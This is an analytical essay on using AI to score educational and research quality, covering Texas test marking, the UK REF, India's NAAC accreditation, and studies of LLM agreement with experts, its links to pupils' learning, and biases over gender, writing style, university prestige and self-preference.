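A redesign in 2023 added many more written answers to the tests, which made them expensive to mark. The Texas Education Agency therefore introduced a computer program that scores most of these answers. The agency trained it on about 3,000 answers that people had already marked, so that it would give the marks a person would. People still mark about a quarter of the answers, including those the program scores with low confidence. In 2024 the agency expected to save $15 million to $20 million a year.

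The program marks one child's answer at a time, and the state calculates the school's rating from hundreds of these marks together with the rest of the test. Random marking errors mostly cancel out across a school, but that doesn't happen when the program consistently gives too low a mark to a kind of writing that the school teaches.

Several school districts sued in August 2024 to stop that year's ratings, partly because of the computer marking, and the state didn't publish them until August 2025.

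### Private scores for the Research Excellence Framework

The UK's Research Excellence Framework (REF) helps determine how about £2 billion of public funding is distributed each year. Expert panels still assign the grades, but universities don't need the panels' permission to use AI before they submit.

The REF-AI report, published in November 2025 by a team led from the University of Bristol, found that some universities were already using generative AI to collect evidence of their research's impact and to help write the accounts of it that go to the REF panels. Some had built their own tools to score research papers before deciding which to submit. Many academics in the study strongly opposed using AI in the REF, while senior managers tended to be more pragmatic. Managers have to find the money for the exercise, which cost about £471 million in 2021, most of it paid by universities.

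A private score can affect what a department submits for assessment, even though the panel never sees the score. Suppose a department must choose between two papers and submits the one its AI tool rates at four stars instead of the one it rates at two. The panel may grade the submitted paper accurately, but it cannot discover that the other was better. Whoever wrote the rejected paper may not learn why it was left out, whereas a lecturer with poor student ratings can at least look at the questionnaire.

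The Texas A&M engineering college uses AI to summarize student comments. These summaries aren't AI quality scores in the strict sense, because the model gives no ratings, but what they include can still influence a decision. If four of 40 students complain about unfair marking, a reader may form quite different opinions of the lecturer depending on whether the summary mentions "some concerns about marking" or leaves them out.

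### The case for adoption

Officials in India want to assess far more institutions than they can now. Only about 40 per cent of universities and 18 per cent of colleges have accreditation, and NAAC wants more than 90 per cent accredited within five years. The Hitavada's *NEP implementation status* (2026) gives official counts of 1,289 universities and 48,246 colleges for 2023–24. On those figures, NAAC would have to raise the number of accredited institutions from about 9,200 to about 44,600.

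If each institution needs a new assessment every five years, that makes roughly 8,900 a year. Sending three people to each for three days would take about 80,000 working days. Divided among 4,000 assessors, roughly the number left after the removals, that is 20 days a year each, which is a lot to ask of people who also work as professors. The new system also relies on people, and at 100 reviewers per institution, NAAC would have to collect some 890,000 sets of answers a year. Answering would take much less time than a visit, but reviewers would have much less reason to do it carefully.

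Speed is a related argument. The Week's *NAAC accreditation processes long bureaucratic and cumbersome Parliamentary panel* (2025) reports that a parliamentary committee called the existing process "long, bureaucratic and cumbersome" and complained about the site visits and yearly reports. The committee's remedy was the pass/fail verdict, which it expected to be simpler and to leave less room for discretion. NAAC could get a good part of the time saving without AI by dropping the grades, shortening the list of parameters and having people check the documents.

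Defenders of student ratings also pointed to low cost and convenience. Both methods offer consistency too. The Indian government wants an "objective" system, and a program can apply the same rule to every college, much as every class gets the same questionnaire. The average rating from a large class is also reliable, but research on student ratings shows that this reliability gives little assurance about learning.

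Preventing corruption is the newer argument for using software, and it was not why universities adopted student ratings. It is also the strongest argument, since a program can't be bribed with gold or a laptop, two of the bribes alleged in a petition to India's Supreme Court. But people can tamper with a computer system. Vajiram & Ravi's *National Assessment and Accreditation Council (NAAC)* cites a news report that an earlier review of NAAC raised concerns about "compromised IT" and "dubious experts". Institutions can also submit false or borrowed documents. One law university's report reproduced two pages of another's, according to Legally India's *Accreditation by rote?* (2016).

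Some of NAAC's more promising checks are simple. Its staff re-examine any institution that gets a surprisingly high grade at its first attempt or rises more than two grades between assessments. Sahasrabudhe said that about half of the institutions re-examined kept their grade, while some dropped by one or two. A spreadsheet could also flag these institutions. AI might find subtler patterns, such as the same photograph in two colleges' reports, but a person would still have to find out which college took it.

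Visits weren't a perfect test either, because universities could rehearse for them. A medical university in Lucknow held mock presentations across its departments before a three-day inspection in 2025. But a visiting team can ask unexpected questions or look at places that aren't on the tour. The team that inspected Gujarat University reported 515 vacant posts, which any good database would show. It also called for better hostels and more inclusive teaching for disabled students, needs that might well not appear in a database.

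Students spend a term in the classroom, which gives them an advantage over both the software and the 100 reviewers. Their ratings may be a poor measure of how much they learned, but they know whether the lecturer came to class. The new Indian system would replace the few reviewers who visit for three days with a larger group who may not visit, and it would rely more on what the institution writes about itself.

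The early developers of student ratings wanted to help teachers improve. Sahasrabudhe similarly argues that NAAC's shorter list of parameters will let institutions see where they scored low and work on those areas before the next assessment. A college that scores low on library provision might buy books or hire one of the consultants NAAC warned about to improve the paragraph on its library.

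## Do AI scores measure quality or only agree with earlier judges?

Researchers nearly always test an AI score by comparing it with human experts' verdicts on the same documents. Those verdicts already exist, and a model that couldn't reproduce them at all would be hard to defend. But agreement with experts shows that a score measures quality only if the experts were measuring quality. Researchers could test student ratings more rigorously by comparing them with exam results. Most AI scores of courses and institutions have not yet been tested in that kind of comparison.

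### ChatGPT and the research panels

In the largest test on whole departments, Kousha and colleagues had ChatGPT 4o-mini grade 1,872 statements about research environments. They compared its scores with the REF panels' grades in each of 34 fields, using rank correlations, which measure only how closely the two orderings of departments match. The correlation was above .7 in 14 fields and between .6 and .7 in another 13. It was highest in sociology, at .79, and was not statistically significant in clinical medicine or in classics, which had only 17 departments.

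Newer models did better in one field but not in another. ChatGPT 5 reached .82 across 58 statements in the field that covers media studies and library science, compared with .67 for 4o-mini. In clinical medicine, ChatGPT 5.1 reached only .31, about the same as the older model.

These are high figures for a model that never saw the tables on income and doctorates. Nobody knows how closely two expert panels would agree, so .7 may be close to the highest correlation a model could reach. But a much cruder method does about as well. Kousha and colleagues cite an analysis by Inglis, Gadd and Stokoe, who used software to sort the contents of 1,888 statements into topics. The topics accounted for about 59 per cent of the variation in the panels' grades, which is equivalent to a correlation of .77. That figure overstates the method's accuracy if, as seems likely, it comes from fitting the topics to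 the same grades. Still, software can apparently get close to the panels' grades from what departments write about, without judging whether any of it is true.

The panels and the model may also both favour famous universities. In the 2014 round, members of the Russell Group, an association of research-intensive universities, tended to get higher grades even after controlling for income and size. ChatGPT may have picked up the same reputations from its training data. That data may even have included the 2021 results, which are public and which successful universities advertised. Kousha and colleagues think it unlikely that the model could match many statements to their grades, but they don't rule it out. They argue that the correlations support both the panels and the model, provided the two are independent. If both favour famous universities, the correlation rises without either becoming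 more accurate.

### Agreement when almost everything passes

The quality assurance service for Ontario's colleges had a panel of three experienced reviewers and an assistant based on ChatGPT audit the same college separately. Belfer, Murgatroyd and colleagues (2026) report in *Integrating Artificial Intelligence into Institutional Quality-Assurance Audits* that the panel and the assistant each judged whether the college met 30 requirements, and that their judgments matched on 28. Gwet's AC1, a measure of agreement that allows for chance, was .924, which the researchers call almost perfect.

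But the human panel decided that the college fully met 27 of the requirements and partially met the other three. An auditor who wrote "Met" 30 times without opening a file would have agreed with the panel on 27, only one fewer than the assistant. AC1 barely separates the two. Its formula is

$$\text{AC1}=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e},\qquad p_e=2\pi(1-\pi)$$

where $p_o$ is the share of verdicts on which the two sides agree, $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, and $\pi$ is the share of "Met" among all the verdicts from both sides. For the assistant, $p_o$ is 28/30 and $\pi$ is 56/60, which gives .924. For the auditor who reads nothing, $p_o$ is 27/30 and $\pi$ is 57/60, which gives .89. Cohen's kappa, an older measure that works out chance agreement from each side's own habits, gives .47 for the assistant and zero for the auditor. Kappa can be harsh when nearly all verdicts are the same, so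 a plain count may be fairer. The panel found three shortcomings, and the assistant found one of them.

The assistant also depended on the panel it was supposed to match. It read transcripts and summaries of the panel's interviews, so it had answers only to the questions the panel had thought to ask. It sometimes filled gaps with general knowledge. The study, published in JUAA's Japanese accreditation journal, *University Evaluation Review*, includes an example. The assistant wrote that the minutes gave few specifics about what the college's advisory committees had changed, then added that it was "standard practice" for such meetings to lead to recommendations. Even if that is generally true, it isn't evidence that this college's meetings led to any.

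The assistant did save time. Belfer and colleagues estimate that each panel member took 62 hours to read the documents and the assistant took less than two, though staff spent many extra hours sorting and uploading files.

The headline figure from a smaller experiment has the same problem. In *Can AI Evaluate Assessment?*, Green, Bao and colleagues tested AI on assessment reports, which explain how a degree programme checks what students learn and what it does with the results. They wrote strong, moderate and weak versions of an invented report for a degree in survival studies. One expert rated all three using a three-item pass/fail checklist and a rubric of seven items, each scored from 1 to 4. ChatGPT-5 and Microsoft's Copilot Pro did the same, five times each.

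Overall, 59 per cent of the AI ratings matched the expert's exactly. ChatGPT matched the expert on 44 per cent of rubric ratings and 87 per cent of checklist ratings, and Copilot on 50 and 89 per cent. Copilot reached 89 per cent on the checklist by passing all nine items every time, when the expert had passed eight. The one item the expert failed was the weak report's section on improvement, which included the plan "We need to recruit better students". ChatGPT passed it in four runs out of five.

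The rubric is more informative because it leaves more room for disagreement. Averaged over the seven items, the expert scored the strong report 1.7 points higher than the weak one, while ChatGPT scored it only 0.7 points higher and Copilot 0.8. One invented report and one expert are thin evidence, but in Ontario, too, the AI agreed readily about good work and missed much of what was wrong.

### Generous markers

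In *A Course Intelligence Platform for Higher Education*, Yuan, Hu and Zhao (2026) describe a system they developed, which more than 100 Chinese universities use for various tasks. Among other functions, it evaluates courses against national standards, with human experts making the final decision. The researchers tested this function on 100 courses from a real review at one university, where course teams had submitted teaching materials, information on assessment and other evidence.

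A score of about 85 out of 100 generally counts as excellent. Kimi, a general-purpose Chinese model, gave 73 of the 100 courses at least that score. A version of Meta's Llama that the researchers had trained further on experts' past ratings gave only 27 courses scores that high. The current version of the paper doesn't say how many courses the experts scored that high, but their scores were distributed more like Llama's. The paper also mentions that reviewers often limit the number of excellent ratings so that the label stays meaningful.

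The trained model also ranked the courses more like the experts did, with a rank correlation of .84 compared with Kimi's .52. That is an improvement if the goal is to predict the experts' ratings. But Llama, which had given some courses scores as low as about 60 before the extra training, gave few extreme scores afterwards. Yuan and colleagues suspect that it had learned the reviewers' tendency to stay near the middle of the scale. If reviewers overvalue a well-presented teaching plan, training on their ratings will teach the model to do the same, and its agreement with them will rise.

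ChatGPT scored generously in the REF experiment despite instructions to be very strict. Its average score was above 3.65 out of 4 in every field. In clinical medicine, it gave the top score to 23 of the 31 departments, while the panel gave that score to four. This helps explain the low correlation in that field, since departments with the same score can't be ranked against each other.

Not every model scores articles higher than experts do. Thelwall (2025), in *Can Smaller Large Language Models Evaluate Research Quality?*, had Google's Gemma score 104,187 journal articles from the same REF. Gemma averaged 2.66 on these articles, compared with 3.10 for the experts and 3.22 for ChatGPT 4o. Gemini, another Google model, hardly differentiates between articles in some settings. Langfeldt, Aksnes and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Departmental Expert Review Quality Scores*, ran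 it 1,740 times on PDFs of 58 articles, and it gave exactly 3 in 95.2 per cent of the runs.

Langfeldt and colleagues offer several reasons why models avoid low scores. Authors describe their own work favourably, and a model that relies on their description has little basis for a low score. A specialist may know that nobody in the field cares about the question, but a model won't find that in the article. Models are also often used to help people improve drafts, which may make them more encouraging.

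A correlation can't show any of this. If a model adds half a star to every department's score, the order and the correlation stay the same. Kousha and colleagues therefore recommend using the ranking and ignoring the scores. This works when a panel assesses many departments at once, but a college that applies for accreditation on its own needs to know whether it passes. In the Chinese test, switching from one model to the other would have changed the number of courses rated excellent by 46.

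### A score from the abstract alone

The 58 articles came from the University of Sheffield's Information School, whose staff had submitted them as their best work. The school's ratings were private, so they could not have been in the models' training data. Langfeldt and colleagues gave the models either the title and abstract or the full text, and averaged 30 scores for each article. The averages correlated moderately with the school's ratings for both kinds of input, and neither kind was consistently better.

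The study covered only 58 articles, so it could have missed a modest advantage for the full text. But Thelwall reports that ChatGPT's scores match experts' scores better when it is given only the title and abstract. Langfeldt and colleagues conclude that the models are guessing quality rather than evaluating it. To judge whether a study is rigorous, a reviewer has to read how the researchers did it. A model that does equally well without the methods section must be basing its scores on something else, perhaps the topic, the type of study and the claims in the abstract.

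The models' written reviews support this. ChatGPT wrote an 800-word review of a 180-word abstract. In another review based only on an abstract, it asked for more detail about the sample and data coding, which the full article provided. Its reviews of the abstract and the full article were also worded very similarly.

Other explanations are less damaging. Models can lose track of information in the middle of a long document, so they may not make good use of the extra text in a full article. The abstract of a published article may also be a fair summary, because peer reviewers have already checked the claims. Human experts might do quite well from abstracts alone too, but the study didn't test that.

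A model's guesses can be right on average and still be wrong in the cases where an evaluation would be most useful. If two articles have equally impressive abstracts but one rests on a botched experiment, a model that guesses from the abstract will score them about the same. An accreditation report could likewise open with a sound summary and reveal in an appendix that half the teaching posts are vacant. Researchers could test whether models overlook such problems by having them score the REF statements again from the opening paragraphs alone.

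A model's consistency doesn't show that it has read carefully either. Gemma gave the same score all five times for 95.7 per cent of the articles, yet its average correlation with the experts was only .24. That figure understates the true correlation, because the REF doesn't publish grades for single articles and Thelwall had to use departmental averages. But even if the true correlation were much higher, Gemma's scores would still be far more reliable than valid.

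### What agreement with experts implies about learning

Suppose that an AI score correlates .8 with expert judgement, close to the best results so far, and that expert judgement correlates .2 with how much students learn. The second figure isn't especially low, since Hardy and Kim cite research in which trained observers' ratings of school lessons correlated with pupils' progress at .09 on one framework and .18 on another. These two correlations don't determine how strongly the AI score correlates with learning, so multiplying them to get .16 isn't valid.

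To see why, put the AI score $A$, the expert judgement $E$ and learning $L$ on scales with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. We can then split $A$ and $L$ into a part that follows the experts and a remainder that is unrelated to them:

$$A=.8E+.6U,\qquad L=.2E+.98V$$

Here $U$ is what the AI score contains apart from the experts' opinion, and $V$ is the learning that the experts' opinion doesn't predict. The numbers .6 and .98 keep the standard deviations at 1, since $.8^2+.6^2=1$ and $.2^2+.98^2\approx 1$. Multiplying the two equations and averaging gives

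$$r_{AL}=(.8)(.2)+(.6)(.98)\,r_{UV}\approx .16+.59\,r_{UV}$$

The correlation between the remainders, $r_{UV}$, can be anything from −1 to 1. The AI score's correlation with learning can therefore be anything from −.43 to .75. For any two known correlations, the limits of the third are

$$r_{AE}\,r_{EL}\pm\sqrt{(1-r_{AE}^2)(1-r_{EL}^2)}$$

The table applies this formula to different levels of agreement with the experts, always assuming that the experts correlate .2 with learning.

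| AI's correlation with experts | Lowest possible correlation with learning | If $r_{UV}$ is zero | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| .50 | −.75 | .10 | .95 |
| .70 | −.56 | .14 | .84 |
| .80 | −.43 | .16 | .75 |
| .90 | −.25 | .18 | .61 |
| .95 | −.12 | .19 | .50 |
| .98 | .00 | .20 | .39 |

The AI would have to agree with the experts almost perfectly before we could be sure that higher scores went with more learning rather than less. But even a small $r_{UV}$, above about .07 when agreement is .8, would make the AI better than the experts. A model's scores may well reflect something useful that the experts overlook, but a study of agreement would count this as an error.

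The extremes are unlikely, because the AI's departures from the experts would have to match the unexplained learning perfectly, and much of that learning is chance. The realistic range depends on why the experts' ratings correlate only .2 with learning. Exam averages may be so noisy that even a perfect judge of teaching could do no better, as the Air Force Academy's figures suggest. In that case the experts are perfect judges, $V$ is pure noise, and the AI score's correlation with learning is .16. But if the experts reach only .2 because they are judging something else, such as how orderly a lesson looks, much more of the range is possible. We can't learn which explanation is true by comparing the AI with the experts.

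Learning isn't always the right criterion. The Ontario auditors check whether a college has certain policies and follows them. A model that reliably found the same gaps would be useful whether or not the policies help students, but it would be misleading to present its results as a measure of how good the teaching is.

Universities trusted student ratings for decades, on better evidence than AI scores have now. Cohen's 68 studies compared ratings directly with exam results, and even their average correlation turned out to be much too high. Most research on AI scores only compares them with expert judgments, and several of the studies are small. One covers a single college in Ontario, another 58 articles in Sheffield, and another a single invented report.

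### Lessons tested against pupils' progress

In schools, researchers have compared AI scores directly with pupils' learning. According to *Automated Evaluation of Classroom Instructional Support with LLMs and BoWs* (2023), Rose Wang and Dorottya Demszky made the first attempt to have an LLM score lesson transcripts on observers' frameworks, and its scores mostly had low-to-modest correlations with human scores. Hardy and Kim later tested 16 models on the same set of lessons and added estimates of how much each teacher's pupils had learned.

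The lessons were fourth- and fifth-grade mathematics classes in four American school districts. Experts had watched them on video and rated aspects such as how the teacher managed behaviour and dealt with pupils' mistakes. Hardy and Kim measured learning by each teacher's value added, as the Air Force Academy study did.

Kendall's tau measures how well two measures agree on the order of lessons. It is the number of pairs of lessons they put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. After adjustment for other influences on pupils' results, the average tau between the models' ratings and learning was −.156, with a confidence interval from −.205 to −.107. If there are no ties, this means that a model rates the more effective teacher's lesson higher in about 42 pairs out of 100, fewer than the 50 expected by chance. For behaviour management,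 tau was −.356, or about 32 pairs out of 100.

The experts' ratings were weakly but positively related to learning on the four main aspects, with taus between .02 and .12. Hardy and Kim calculated these taus without the adjustments they used for the models, so the gap between experts and models is approximate. Models that agreed more with the experts were no better at identifying the lessons of effective teachers, and many were worse. In the equation above, $r_{UV}$ was negative, meaning that where the models departed from the experts, they tended to give higher scores to teachers whose pupils learned less.

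Combining the models didn't help either. Hardy and Kim tried giving more weight to models that did well on tests of teaching knowledge, and using only the ratings on which three models agreed, but both methods often made the results worse. On the measure of dealing with mistakes, the weighting moved the typical tau from about −.15 to −.28. Averaging removes errors that differ from model to model, but these models tended to make the same errors. Models designed to reason at length did no better than comparable ones without that ability.

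These results have limitations. A short stretch of one lesson is a poor guide to a year's teaching, and value added is a noisy estimate. Both problems should pull the correlations towards zero, but not below it. The confidence intervals may be too narrow, because the 103,148 ratings come from far fewer lessons and the models share their errors. Much stronger models have also come out since those Hardy and Kim tested, which included DeepSeek-R1 and V3.1. The newer models may do better, but closer agreement with experts would not be enough to show it.

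Transcripts do seem to contain the necessary information. Hardy (2025), in *Measuring Teaching with LLMs*, built custom models that represent each sentence of a lesson as a set of numbers. These models analysed transcripts as well as human raters did, and their combined scores correlated with how much pupils learned. The contrast with the general-purpose models suggests that building a model for the task matters more than choosing a clever prompt. But we know the scores track learning only because Hardy compared the two.

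### Students as the yardstick

*AI-based teaching evaluations* (Ben Zion, Yakov and colleagues, 2025) compared AI assessments of university lectures with a different criterion, students' evaluations of the same courses. The AI assessed transcripts of 1,222 hours of recorded lectures from 32 courses. Its assessments agreed significantly with the students' evaluations, especially on the structure and logical flow of the lectures, and less well on how clearly the lecturer explained things.

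Ben Zion and colleagues want an alternative to student surveys partly because surveys are prone to bias. Yet they judge the AI by how closely its scores match those surveys. If the AI gives a lecturer with a foreign accent a higher score than the students do, it may have avoided their bias, but the difference still lowers its measured agreement. The weaker agreement on clarity is also hard to interpret. The AI may have missed something students noticed, such as mumbling or an unreadable slide, or the students may have mistaken a smooth delivery for a clear explanation.

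The link to learning is weaker here than with experts. The corrected estimate for all 97 multisection studies is a correlation of .12 between student ratings and exam results. Even if an AI score correlated .8 with ratings, its correlation with exam results could then be anywhere from −.50 to .69. With 32 courses, a simple correlation is significant above about .35, so a significant result may still be well below .8.

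Recorded lectures would allow a better test in courses where several lecturers teach parallel sections and all the students sit the same exam. Researchers could have the AI score each lecturer's transcripts and see whether the higher-scoring lecturers' students did better in that exam and in later courses.

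## Which biases do AI scores inherit and which do they remove?

Comparing AI scores with expert judgments can't reveal a bias that the model shares with the experts. Researchers therefore test for bias by changing one detail that ought not to matter, such as the name on a paper, and checking whether the score changes. Few of these experiments concern teaching, but together with what we know about the causes of bias in student ratings, they give a fair idea of which biases AI scores will inherit.

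### Mood and the design of the form

Cookies and rainy weather can affect how students rate teaching, but they don't affect an LLM, so AI scores based on documents or lesson transcripts should be free of students' moods. Scores based on student comments will still reflect those moods. When researchers coded comments by hand, the results closely matched the students' ratings, so whatever lowers ratings on a rainy day probably makes the comments more negative too.

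Replacing human readers with AI removes the effect of the reader's mood. Chamberland and colleagues point out that one harsh comment can stick in a reader's memory and outweigh many kind ones. They cite a study by Fuller and colleagues in which ChatGPT found much the same themes in course comments as human coders did, without reacting to how emotional the criticism was.

*Impacts of Histories and Models on LLM Grading* (2026), a study of graduate students' reports on research papers, found that an LLM's grades depended partly on what it had already graded in the same session, a little as a person's can depend on mood. The study recommends a fresh session for each piece of work. Kousha and colleagues scored each REF statement separately, which avoids this problem but meant that ChatGPT couldn't compare a department with others in its field, as a human panel can. That may be partly why it gave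 top marks to so many departments of clinical medicine.

The format of the question matters for models as well as for students. *Need or Reputation?* (AlDahoul, Abdul Karim and Tan, 2026) asked five LLMs to play a professor receiving requests for articles, data or a CV. Every model granted every request when they came one at a time, whatever the requester's country. Preferences appeared only when the model had to choose between two people. Similarly, in student evaluations, a gender gap appeared on the ten-point scale but not on the six-point scale. A pass mark that nearly every college clears could hide a preference that would matter a good deal in a ranking.

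### Students who leave no comment

An AI that reads only documents doesn't depend on which students answer the questionnaire. One that reads comments depends on it even more than the old average did, because students have to fill in the form and then also take the trouble to write something. Suppose again that 36 per cent of a class fills in the form, and that half of those students write a comment. If the commenters would give the teacher an average of 4.2 and everyone else 3.9, a score that reflected the comments perfectly would be too high by

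$$(1-.18)(4.2-3.9)\approx 0.25$$

The ordinary average was 0.19 too high with the same difference between students who tick the boxes and those who don't. The commenters could just as well be the angriest students, which would make the score too low.

Researchers who build tools for reading student comments seldom consider the students who didn't write any. Of the 421 studies that Eicher and da Silva mapped, only 27 gave enough information to calculate the share of students who wrote comments, and only 22 discussed whether the missing students might have answered differently.

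AI summaries can underrepresent minority opinions. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested 18 LLMs on public opinion rather than course comments. In one part of the study, 1,000 Americans gave their views on tariffs, another 1,000 described how AI was changing their lives, and all of them said whether they thought most people disagreed with them. The LLMs summarised the answers, and a program trained on human judgements rated how well each summary represented each person, from 0 to 1. Ratings were lower for people who thought they were in a minority, by up to 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on AI. They were also lower for opinions that software had identified as unusual, while randomly chosen groups differed by only 0.001 to 0.002.

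These gaps are small, and any short summary has to leave something out. The rating program is also only a rough guide, since its scores correlated with people's at about .48. But if summaries of course comments behave the same way, they will increase or reduce the bias in the comments, depending on which students are prejudiced. For an Arab lecturer in Israel with mostly Jewish students, a summary could leave out the kinder comments of the Arab minority. In the North Carolina online course, three students who gave very low marks produced most of the gap between the man's name and the woman's, so a summary that left them out would have been fairer than the average.

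The Texas A&M system flags hate speech, personal attacks and harassment for administrators and leaves them out of the summary. Eicher and da Silva cite reviews which found that students direct abusive comments especially at women and marginalised groups, so the filter should reduce that bias. It does not change the tick-box scores that the same students gave.

### Prejudice in the comments and in the model

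A filter for abusive comments will let milder prejudice through. Eicher and da Silva describe an Australian university where teachers from non-English-speaking backgrounds received lower ratings and more negative comments. An AI score based on an accurate analysis of those comments would reproduce the penalty. Gender gaps there varied by faculty and didn't always show in the tone of the comments, so a score based on comments might miss a gap in the ratings.

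The model can also add its own stereotypes. Huang (2024), in *Unveiling Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4 to write student evaluations of two invented lecturers, Mary Woods and John Woods, in six subjects. GPT-4 used words about being approachable and supportive more often for Mary and words about being entertaining more often for John. It was given only a name, a gender and a subject for each lecturer, so the difference must come from associations in its training.

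Texas A&M's gender-neutral placeholder, a name like "Jordan Taylor", gives the model less information about the instructor's gender. But a comment that begins "She was always" still reveals it unless the software also changes the pronouns.

Stereotypes seem to affect a model's scores much less than they affect its descriptions. Howell, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Prestige over merit*, had GPT-4o-mini review the same ten scientific papers thousands of times under 40 invented names. On average, the author's gender or race changed the scores by 0.3 per cent or less. By comparison, male students at Maastricht rated female instructors 0.2 points lower, which is about 5 per cent of a typical rating.

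Yet when Howell and colleagues had another OpenAI model invent CVs for the same names, 55 per cent of the men and 31 per cent of the women had tenure. The real American figures are 54 and 41 per cent. Howell and colleagues suggest that models score men and women about equally because AI companies train them not to discriminate. That is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it.

Other models show more gender bias, and its direction varies. *Justice in Judgment* (Macharla Vasu, Sheth and colleagues, 2025) tested nine LLMs on 252 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference. Mistral Small tended to rate papers higher under women's names, and Llama 3.1 8B under men's.

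On this evidence, a model that judges work directly will probably show less gender bias than students do. But a name on a research paper is a weaker cue to gender than a term spent listening to someone, and neither experiment had a model score teaching. Studies of tools built for student comments add little evidence, since only 34 of the 421 reported how well their software worked for different groups, and eight used a formal measure of fairness.

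### Marks lost for writing style

An AI that reads a lesson transcript can't hear the lecturer's accent, so accent bias should shrink. The transcription software may introduce another bias, though, as Huang cites a 2017 study in which speech recognition made more mistakes with women's voices. The transcript also keeps the lecturer's choice of words, which can reveal a lot about them. *Marked Pedagogies* (2026) cites research in which LLMs inferred students' identities from their essays and favoured standard academic English. Removing the name from a document may therefore not be enough to prevent bias.

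Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026), in *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, tested the effect of style on grades. They wrote correct answers to 20 questions each in mathematics, programming and essay writing. Then they rewrote every answer three times, with grammar errors, in slang, and in the phrasing of a non-native speaker, while trying to keep the content the same. Two LLMs graded everything from 1 to 10. The prompt told them not to penalise grammar, spelling, writing style or non-standard English. The essays still lost marks:

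| Change to the essay | Points lost with Llama 3.3 | Points lost with Qwen 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Informal language | 1.90 | 1.20 |
| Non-native phrasing | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| Grammar errors | 0.60 | 0.30 |

In mathematics and programming, style made little or no difference. The only significant penalty was the 0.40 points Qwen deducted for non-native phrasing in mathematics.

Part of the penalty for slang may be fair. "U gotta subtract 5 from both sides" is correct algebra, but an argument about social policy can lose precision when rewritten in slang. Non-native phrasing and grammar errors should do less damage to an argument, yet they also lowered scores. The experiment had no version without the instruction to ignore style, so the instruction may have reduced these penalties somewhat, but it clearly didn't eliminate them.

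A university's description of itself is more like an essay than algebra. If the penalty for non-native phrasing carried over, a college whose staff write in their second language would lose about one point in ten, however good its teaching was. REF panels, which struggled to ignore good writing, might also penalize such a college. But Jadhav and colleagues didn't have people grade the rewritten essays, so we can't tell whether the models amplify the human bias or only inherit it.

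### Famous universities

Students rate their own courses and seldom compare universities, so research on their ratings provides little evidence about bias towards famous institutions. Research on expert panels is more useful. Kousha and colleagues cite a 2011 article by Taylor, which reported that some British universities benefited from a "halo effect" in an assessment before the 2014 REF. Pinar and Unlu analysed 1,790 submissions to the 2014 REF and found evidence that panels favoured the Russell Group. Departments with a member on the panel also got higher grades than their income and size would predict.

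Neither result proves favouritism. Russell Group universities may have better research environments in ways that income and size don't capture, and panels may recruit from good departments. But if panel members favour their colleagues, an AI would remove that bias, since it has no colleagues. It may still have learned universities' reputations from its training data.

Howell and colleagues varied the author's university as well as the author's name. They used two prestigious universities, Harvard and Stanford, and two much less prestigious ones, Bridgewater State and California State University, Stanislaus. Identical papers attributed to the less prestigious universities scored 1.0 per cent lower when GPT-4o-mini acted as a journal editor and 0.6 per cent lower when it acted as a reviewer. The share of reviews recommending rejection rose from 6.7 to 7.2 per cent.

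These effects are small, though larger than the average effects of gender and race. All ten papers had already appeared in a leading journal, and Howell and colleagues expect reputation to matter more for borderline work. GPT-4o-mini also scored the 1,872 REF statements.

All nine models that Macharla Vasu and colleagues tested favoured highly ranked universities. The printed ratings partly hide this preference, because in most comparisons they were the same whichever university's name was on the paper. Before an LLM prints a score, it calculates a probability for each possible score. If it gives 6 a 60 per cent probability and 7 a 40 per cent probability, it may print 6, although the probability-weighted average is 6.4.

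For accepted papers, the printed ratings of Ministral 8B, a small model, were higher for the stronger university in 4.3 per cent of comparisons and for the weaker one in 1.5 per cent. With the hidden averages, the figures were 68.6 and 26.6 per cent. Some of those differences may be only a hundredth of a point, so the figures show the direction of the bias better than its size. They also suggest a drawback of averaging repeated runs, as in the REF experiment. The mean of many runs moves towards the hidden average, so it may reveal a preference that a single score would hide.

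Removing the university's name only helps if the model can't guess it. Howell and colleagues took the authors' names off ten papers, but GPT-4o-mini still identified who wrote six of them, and the researchers had to alter the titles and abstracts to prevent this. A REF statement contains far more identifying detail, and Kousha and colleagues think an LLM could easily work out which department one describes. They withheld the university-wide statements partly because these might have biased the scores towards the university's reputation.

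Even a model with no prior information about a university could infer from its statement whether it was rich. Kousha and colleagues looked at the 29 statements in their own field that ChatGPT 5 had given 3.5 stars or less. It mentioned funding as a weakness in all 29 and limited international activity in 26. It described one department's total income of £480,000 as "modest". Income is a legitimate part of a research environment, but the researchers couldn't tell whether the model allowed for differences in funding between disciplines.

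In some tasks, models favour the worse-off. In the experiment with the imaginary professor, the three large commercial models tended to favour the person from the Global South, mostly when that person's country was poor. Two small models, Gemma and Llama, favoured the Global North. The experiment tested decisions about who should get help rather than judgements of quality, but a regulator that switches models to save money could still change which institutions benefit from the bias.

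### Scoring text from the same model

LLMs also tend to overrate their own work. In *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great*, Chen, Haldar and colleagues (2026) collected feedback on 90 students' explanations of short pieces of computer code. Nine teaching assistants wrote 270 messages, and OpenAI's o1 wrote 90. Three researchers scored all 360 without knowing who had written each one, and then o1 scored them too. Compared with the researchers, o1 gave its own feedback higher marks and the assistants' feedback lower marks.

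The researchers also rated o1's feedback higher on average, at 8.5 out of 10 against about 7.9. The model therefore had the order right but exaggerated the gap. It could have done this without recognising its own writing. If o1 misreads a student's answer when it writes the feedback, it may well misread the answer in the same way when it scores the feedback, and so miss the mistake.

Universities that use generative AI to help write their REF submissions may therefore gain an unintended advantage if the assessor's model shares the writing model's tendencies. Buying the scoring model from a different company might not solve the problem, since Chen and colleagues cite research suggesting that the preference persists across models. Eicher and da Silva similarly warn against relying on agreement between two LLMs, since both may be making the same mistake.

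### One judge for every institution

Averaging can't remove a mistake that all the raters share. Suppose that the raters' shared bias has a standard deviation of $\sigma_b$ and that their individual errors, which are independent, have a standard deviation of $\sigma_e$. The error variance of an average of $n$ ratings is then

$$\sigma_b^2+\frac{\sigma_e^2}{n}$$

With $\sigma_b=0.3$ and $\sigma_e=1$, the average of forty ratings has a mean squared error of $0.09+0.025=0.115$. With four thousand ratings, this falls to about 0.09, so a hundred times as many ratings reduce the typical error only from 0.34 points to 0.30. This applies both to students who share a stereotype and to repeated runs of one model.

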